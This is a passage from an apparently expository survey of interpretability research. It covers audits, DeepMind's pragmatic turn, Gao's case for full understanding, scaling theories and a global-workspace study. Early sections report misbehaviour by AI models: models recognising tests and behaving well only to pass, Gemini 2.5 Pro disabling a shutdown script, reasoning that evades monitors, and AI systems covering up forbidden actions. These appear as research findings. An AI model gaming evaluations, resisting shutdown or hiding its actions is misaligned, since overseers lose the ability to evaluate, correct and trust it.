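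They describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the behaviour, a grader could recognise it, and the harmful training was brief and narrow, so it probably changed little else. A full training run for a new model might change thousands of features for harmless reasons.

### When a model recognises a test

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

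The 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests present unusual temptations and the vector removed only part of the awareness. If the vector worked in half of the cases, for example, and the model behaved perfectly in the rest, the misbehavior rate where it worked would be 16%. Subtracting a vector can also disturb other things the model is doing. Still, the result showed before release that the original 0% could not be trusted.

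SAEs did not beat the steering vector at this task, although researchers had hoped SAEs would provide cleaner directions for concepts. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the case to argue for trying simple methods first. The result fits the earlier comparisons, because the auditors already knew which concept they were looking for.

Auditors have a harder task when a model treats a situation as a test without mentioning it and they do not yet suspect this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a model trained to describe activations in words. The descriptions mentioned that Claude was being evaluated even when its answers did not. The researchers needed to confirm this with other methods, because the training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. *The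 pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of judging interpretability by task scores, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may make up thoughts.

Dictionaries have an advantage in audits because each feature has a fixed direction and an auditor can look up every text on which it fires. But written descriptions are easier to use and can express ideas that no single feature covers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn these dictionaries, a valuable tool and introduces a variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

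Some audits do not require examining a model's internals. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, and a message warned that requesting the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied.

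Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort, but it only works if the reasoning records what led to the action. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An investigation like the one into Gemini might therefore fail on a newer model.

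### Features in a protein model

In science, researchers can often compare a model's features with facts established without the model, a check that audits of chatbots usually lack. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They compared the features with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database maintained by experts.

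In a single layer, up to 2,548 features corresponded closely to known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. They covered up to 143 concepts. Only 46 of the layer's own units corresponded closely to a concept, and they covered 15 concepts. This is weaker evidence for a dictionary than it looks, because the units were entries in the layer's output vector, which are arbitrary coordinates like those of the residual stream, rather than MLP neurons. A dictionary also has many more entries that could match a concept by chance.

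The features also helped reveal gaps in the database. One feature, which usually fires on a short pattern called the Nudix box, fired on a protein for which Swiss-Prot did not list one. Simon and Zou found the pattern recorded in another database, InterPro. This confirms that the feature can find real Nudix boxes that are missing from Swiss-Prot. But InterPro already listed this one, so biologists did not need the model to find it. To show that features can lead to new biology, researchers would have to use one to predict something that no database contains and then confirm it in a laboratory.

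### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Under the new approach, which Nanda and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, the team would start with a problem important to making advanced AI safe, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method worked best on that task. They cite the trial by Marks and colleagues as a good example of such a task, because an auditor can succeed at it only by learning something true about the model.

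They think that AI as capable as people across most tasks may arrive fairly soon, and that today's models already behave in ways worth investigating. Partly for these reasons, they argue that a team with limited time should work on problems where it can make a difference before such AI arrives.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately a dictionary rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. They now consider relying on that measure a serious mistake, because nobody knew what level of error would be good enough or what a small improvement made possible. Their prediction that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar data also proved mostly false.

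Like Peng and colleagues, they consider SAEs powerful for discovering things such as hidden goals and planning ahead, but think researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. They cut back on SAE research because they thought it did not justify the effort the field was putting into it. They accept that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time, and think some researchers should continue it.

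Nanda has expressed stronger doubts elsewhere. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. More time would not necessarily resolve these doubts.

Critics think the new approach could discourage the research most likely to produce real understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources but compete on task scores with methods that don't, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Nanda and colleagues admit that they may miss such breakthroughs,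 but reply that many researchers already prefer open-ended work because they enjoy it, so the field is unlikely to run short of it.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the studies of GPT-4's dictionary and of weight-sparse models, defended the more ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao presents this as a personal view and gives two main reasons for it.

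Two explanations can predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test provides a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly and can expose assumptions the programmer had not noticed.

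Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working than developers who found a fix by trial and error. This weighs against DeepMind's concern about time, because quick methods may be least reliable on the systems that matter most.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. One possible test, described earlier, replaces a model's activations with predictions from written labels. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't change the model's behaviour, then checks whether it does.

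Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones, such as replacing one neuron at a time. Gao believes in the goal and sees the zero as evidence that there is plenty of room to measure improvement. If Gao is right, the field is still far from a complete account of any model.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits in weight-sparse models with a well-known 2022 circuit for a simple language task. The 2022 circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The sparse models' circuits handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the sparse models were trained from scratch to be readable, but expects that researchers can extend the technique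 to existing models. The next target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible in principle. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts does not solve this, because the person can't be certain of an answer without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it. Self-repair makes this harder in practice. When someone ablates one part of a model, later parts compensate, so the experiment can make an important part look unimportant.

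Another commenter supports Gao, arguing that if developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model to avoid it, they may teach it to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. Developers who understood the cause of the behaviour might be able to correct it directly. This applies to the toxic persona feature, which is useful as a warning only as long as nobody trains models to keep it low.

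### Urgency and doubt at Anthropic

Lindsey's statement of December 2026 moved Anthropic's team away from trying to break models down completely, a similar direction to DeepMind's. The reasons Lindsey lists first differ from DeepMind's and mostly concern what safety work now requires. Models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems, and monitors that read activations become more important.

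Lindsey also refers to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what in the situation led the model to act and whether it represented the action as forbidden. They need an answer about that one event, soon enough to act on and clear enough to explain in public. A complete catalogue of features might eventually provide that answer, but so might a steering vector, a few features or an attribution graph.

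The team now focuses on detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction. Using several levels changes the team's method as well as its timetable, because it treats a list of components as only one useful way to describe a model.

We can separate urgency from doubts about the methods by imagining that AI progress stopped for 20 years. Anthropic would have much less reason to prefer results within 18 months, and Nanda and colleagues' argument about timing would be much weaker. But the failure of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data would still be evidence against those dictionaries, and the problem of hidden structure would remain. Urgency can also be a reason to seek understanding. Amodei argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that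 nobody can stop AI progress but people can steer it, which gives them a reason to learn how the models work while they still can.

AI laboratories are still interested in a complete account of neural networks. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying Goodfire or working with it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. Cammarata wants AI agents to run experiments on the parts of networks at a scale people could not manage. A small team spent months on the curve detectors, so agents that could do such work in hours would considerably weaken the argument from urgency. The agents would still need a way to show that their explanations were complete, and no one has yet done that on Gao's strictest tests, even for a small model.

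## What general theories explain that a list of features does not

To show that an account of a model is complete, researchers need some idea of how much there was to find. A list of features can't provide this on its own, but a general theory of learning might, because it is meant to predict, from the training process and the data, what any network trained that way will be like.

### A mechanics of learning

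Simon and colleagues, who compare such a theory to physics and interpretability to biology, want it to predict quantities that researchers can measure during training. Most of these are averages over many weights or examples. They give five lines of evidence that a theory of this kind is emerging:

- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. For example, a deep network without nonlinearities learns the strongest patterns in its data first and the weaker ones later.
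- Networks often become easier to analyse if theorists treat their width or depth as infinite.
- Simple empirical laws connect large-scale measurements, such as a model's loss and its size.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different training settings. One result lets engineers tune the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, on a small model and reuse it on a large one.
- Different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

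The work on infinite width addresses whether a network has any features to list. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. Scaling down the large network's output makes its weights grow during training and gather around the three directions that the small network uses. If the output is scaled up instead, the error still falls, but the weights hardly move from their random starting values, so a list of those neurons' features would mostly describe how they were initialized.

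One of the field's clearest numerical predictions concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around the current weights in the most curved direction. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as (s/2)w², where s is the sharpness. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight as follows:

$$w \;\to\; w - \eta s w = (1-\eta s)\,w$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5. The weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and its distance from the minimum grows from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The weight converges only if the sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which gives a limit of 20 here.

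In three kinds of image classifier, sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed there. Training did not diverge, because growing jumps in the weights push them towards flatter regions. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the level at which sharpness settles, a prediction that doesn't require examining individual neurons. The result applies to training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is not how large language models are trained. Simon and colleagues list as open questions why sharpness rises in the first place and how its levelling off affects the features that a network learns.

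Critics of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* think results like this one show how little the field has delivered. Most of its theories explain what engineers had already observed. The rule for reusing learning rates is the main exception, and engineers could have found it by trial and error or with a much simpler model. The critics also object to the paper's title, since a theory that ignores the algorithms inside particular networks would cover only part of the subject. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

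Some sceptics think the missing theory is about data, because a model can generalise only if its training data shares structure with the new task. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary but think a theory of learning is also needed, because different models can learn different things from the same text.

### Skills that a model either has or lacks

One theory of learning implies that a catalogue is the right kind of explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. It proposes that models learn "quanta", modules that each retrieve a fact, run an algorithm or perform some other basic skill. In this theory, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most useful ones first.

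They also assumed that the quanta's frequencies follow a power law. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, text calls for the k-th one with a frequency of:

$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}}$$

Suppose a model has learned the first n quanta, and each missing one costs the same amount whenever the text calls for it. The remaining loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the missing quanta:

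$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+\alpha}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the model's size N, so the remaining loss falls as 1/N^α. If data is the limit instead, and a model learns a quantum only after it appears some minimum number of times in the training data, the exponent becomes α/(1+α). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the derivation to models limited by both size and training text.

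When α is small, the theory implies a huge number of small quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia family of language models. At that value, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its remaining loss. A list of the million most common quanta would still not cover 30% of the cases where text requires one, and a list of a billion would not cover 17%.

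Michaud and colleagues conclude that if they are right, understanding a network means listing its quanta. Each quantum would be a skill, though, and a skill may use many neurons. The 28 neurons that matter most for addition in Llama-3.1-8B could count as one quantum, or as six if each group of neurons with the same period is a separate skill.

### What tests of the theory found

The theory works on artificial data designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small logic puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss across all puzzles fell smoothly.

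Language fits the theory less neatly, because the Pythia models' predictions for most tokens improve at several model sizes, not just one. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but a process with no discrete steps would produce the same pattern. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

They also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted well and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients mean the model uses the same weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The size of the kth largest group fell roughly as 1/k^1.24, while the loss curve implied 1/k^1.08. They put the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test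 of it.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that the quanta researchers discover often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent even though some build on others.

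It is also unclear whether learning is discrete. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that build up internal features gradually before their performance suddenly jumps, so a jump does not show that the features were learned all at once. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the power law by deriving it from first principles, but suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

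In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) allow quanta to depend on one another. In their version, a network learns a quantum sooner if more examples need it, or if quanta the network already has make it easier to learn. They tested this on logic puzzles in which some answers build on others. When the simpler and harder puzzles were about equally common, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the harder ones were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently without building on the simpler answers. Two networks that solve the same puzzles could therefore contain different parts.

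Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to write numbers in English words, using 300 examples, and recovered candidate quanta from its training history. A second model built from these units chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Units related to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, responded only weakly, and the transformer made its worst mistakes on such numbers. They have not tried the method on ordinary text or on a large language model.

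### Smooth loss without a list of skills

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for quanta if something else would produce one anyway. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that interference between features in superposition would. The average squared overlap between random directions is one divided by the number of dimensions, and Liu and Gore expect the loss from interference to shrink in the same proportion. They add terms for depth and training time:

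$$L = \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + L_0$$

Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ is the number of layers, τ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The frequencies of features affect the constants in the numerators but not the exponents. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of weights grows as the cube of the width, so the loss from limited size falls as one over the cube root of the number of weights. The formulas fit the Pythia models and two other families well, though the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms thoroughly.

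Both groups of researchers used Pythia models, yet one arrived at an exponent of 0.083 and the other at one third. Part of the reason is probably that Liu and Gore subtract L₀ before measuring the slope. Anyone who tried to estimate the number of quanta from the loss would get very different answers depending on which exponent they used:

| Exponent α | Source | Growth in quanta needed to halve the remaining loss |
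|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | Average loss of the Pythia models | 4,200 times |
| 0.24 | Sizes of the groups found in the smallest Pythia model | 18 times |
| 0.33 | Liu and Gore's formula, read as if quanta caused it | 8 times |

A better test of a theory is whether it can predict an exponent without fitting the loss curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did this for the amount of training data in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured two properties of a collection of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they write as 1/n^β. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text is visible. When n preceding tokens are visible, the uncertainty that looking further back could still remove falls as 1/n^γ.

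With P tokens of training data, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a distant token only if the correlation is stronger than the noise, which sets a limit on how far back it can usefully look:

$$n^{*} \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}, \qquad L - L_\infty \propto (n^{*})^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

In a collection of simple stories, γ was 0.325. If β were 1, 100 times as much text would let the model look back ten times as far and cut the remaining loss by about half. The predicted exponents closely matched those of small language models trained on the stories and on Wikipedia articles. The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns whatever is within the distance it can look back, which probably isn't true of shallow networks.

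### Two theories of internal structure

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats learning as a choice between regions of possible weights. After n examples, it favors the region with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss there and λ is lower if many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a better one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. After 1,000 examples, the better solution's first term is 10 lower but its second is 138 higher, so the theory favors the crude one. After 100,000 examples, the first term is 1,000 lower and the second only 230 higher, so it favors the better one. The theory therefore predicts that internal structure appears in stages, usually from simple to complex. However, the formula describes an ideal statistical learner and applies to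 gradient descent only by analogy. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers. Changes in λ divided the training into stages, which matched the model's progress from common pairs of tokens to longer phrases and then to attention heads that continue repeated text.

Belief-state geometry starts from the process that generates the data. If a hidden machine with three internal states writes the text, an ideal reader can't see which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each one and updates all three after every token. The probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for some machines the possible points form a fractal. The theory predicts that a model trained on the text will contain the same pattern. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of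 such a machine and found that a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle reproduced the fractal. A dictionary of features could approximate the same points but wouldn't explain why they lie where they do. But nobody knows what machine would generate ordinary English, so researchers can't work out in advance what pattern to look for in a large language model.

### A small workspace of unspoken words

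*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a general principle about how a trained model uses its representations. It argues that much of the model's flexible reasoning relies on a small set of them, each tied to a word the model could output. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a few items at a time to many specialised processes.

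They find these representations with the J-lens, the readout that Shone and Dunlap applied to neurons. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream h at one token t would alter the final residual stream at that token or a later one, t′. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

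Researchers can multiply an activation by this matrix, then apply the model's usual step for turning the final stream into word scores. This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Each token in the vocabulary also gets its own direction at each layer, which researchers can add, remove or swap for another.

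For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of a set of 50 two-step questions.

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the output, so changing them should change the output. The tasks that a swap does not affect are more informative. The researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage with questions and tasks. They swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question, not those of the passage. Sonnet then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

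Character counts show the same split. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of limited width, the J-lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping the counts did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Sonnet for a line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Someone using only the J-lens would have missed the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku.

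About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Massive activations show that variance is a poor guide to importance, so the researchers also tested the workspace's effect on answers. They split the representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as "China", into the part inside the workspace and the much larger remainder. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the workspace further on.

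They then removed the ten strongest directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The model therefore does much of its work outside the workspace, including much of its grammar and routine recall. The J-lens also shows little in the first third of the layers and has no single entry for an idea that takes several tokens to write.

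Some of what seems to be missing may be present but hard to detect. In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version of the original lens. The original averages over all token positions with equal weight, including positions that contribute mostly noise. The new version largely ignores groups of activations that give poor readouts, and shows intermediate steps more reliably.

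The workspace study also measured how widely the rest of the network uses a direction, which an ordinary catalogue leaves out. MLPs in the middle layers amplify the J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The directions that individual neurons write are amplified no more than random ones. A list of neurons could include every neuron that helps to write "spider" without showing that "spider" is one of the few things many later parts of the network can use.

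### Does a catalogue need a theory to be complete?

Cagnetta and colleagues can estimate how much more text would be needed to halve a small model's remaining loss, which a list of the model's features could not provide. But their formula cannot explain why Haiku answered "Austin", or why one neuron fires for both a Gospel and a password cracker. The formula predicts an average, which can follow a law even if the parts behind it differ from one training run to the next.

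A theory could help people making catalogues more directly if it predicted which parts a network will have. Theory did predict this in the 200-neuron and logic-puzzle experiments, but both used toy tasks where the researchers already knew what there was to learn.

Researchers can partly check a catalogue of an existing model without a theory of learning. They can replace the model's activations with what the catalogue predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also use a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Suppose each token depends on one main part, and 300 tokens in a sample of 10,000 depend on a part that appears only once in the sample. Then about 3% of new tokens should depend on a part that is not in the sample.

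That estimate requires the new text to come from the same source as the sample, which isn't the case for jailbreaks. It also requires researchers to agree on when two tokens use the same part, which they can't yet do reliably because a larger dictionary may split one San Francisco feature into eleven. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature as an open problem, and ask whether sparse features might arise because training favours simple functions. An answer could help researchers decide what should count as an entry. They could then use the quanta theory to help estimate how many entries are missing, but only once its exponent is known more precisely.

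A model has a finite number of weights, so in principle researchers could show that a catalogue of features is complete by explaining what every weight does. That explanation would apply even to inputs nobody has tried, and it would not require a theory of learning. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's short rules covered at most 15% of the nonzero weights, even in a small model trained to be readable.
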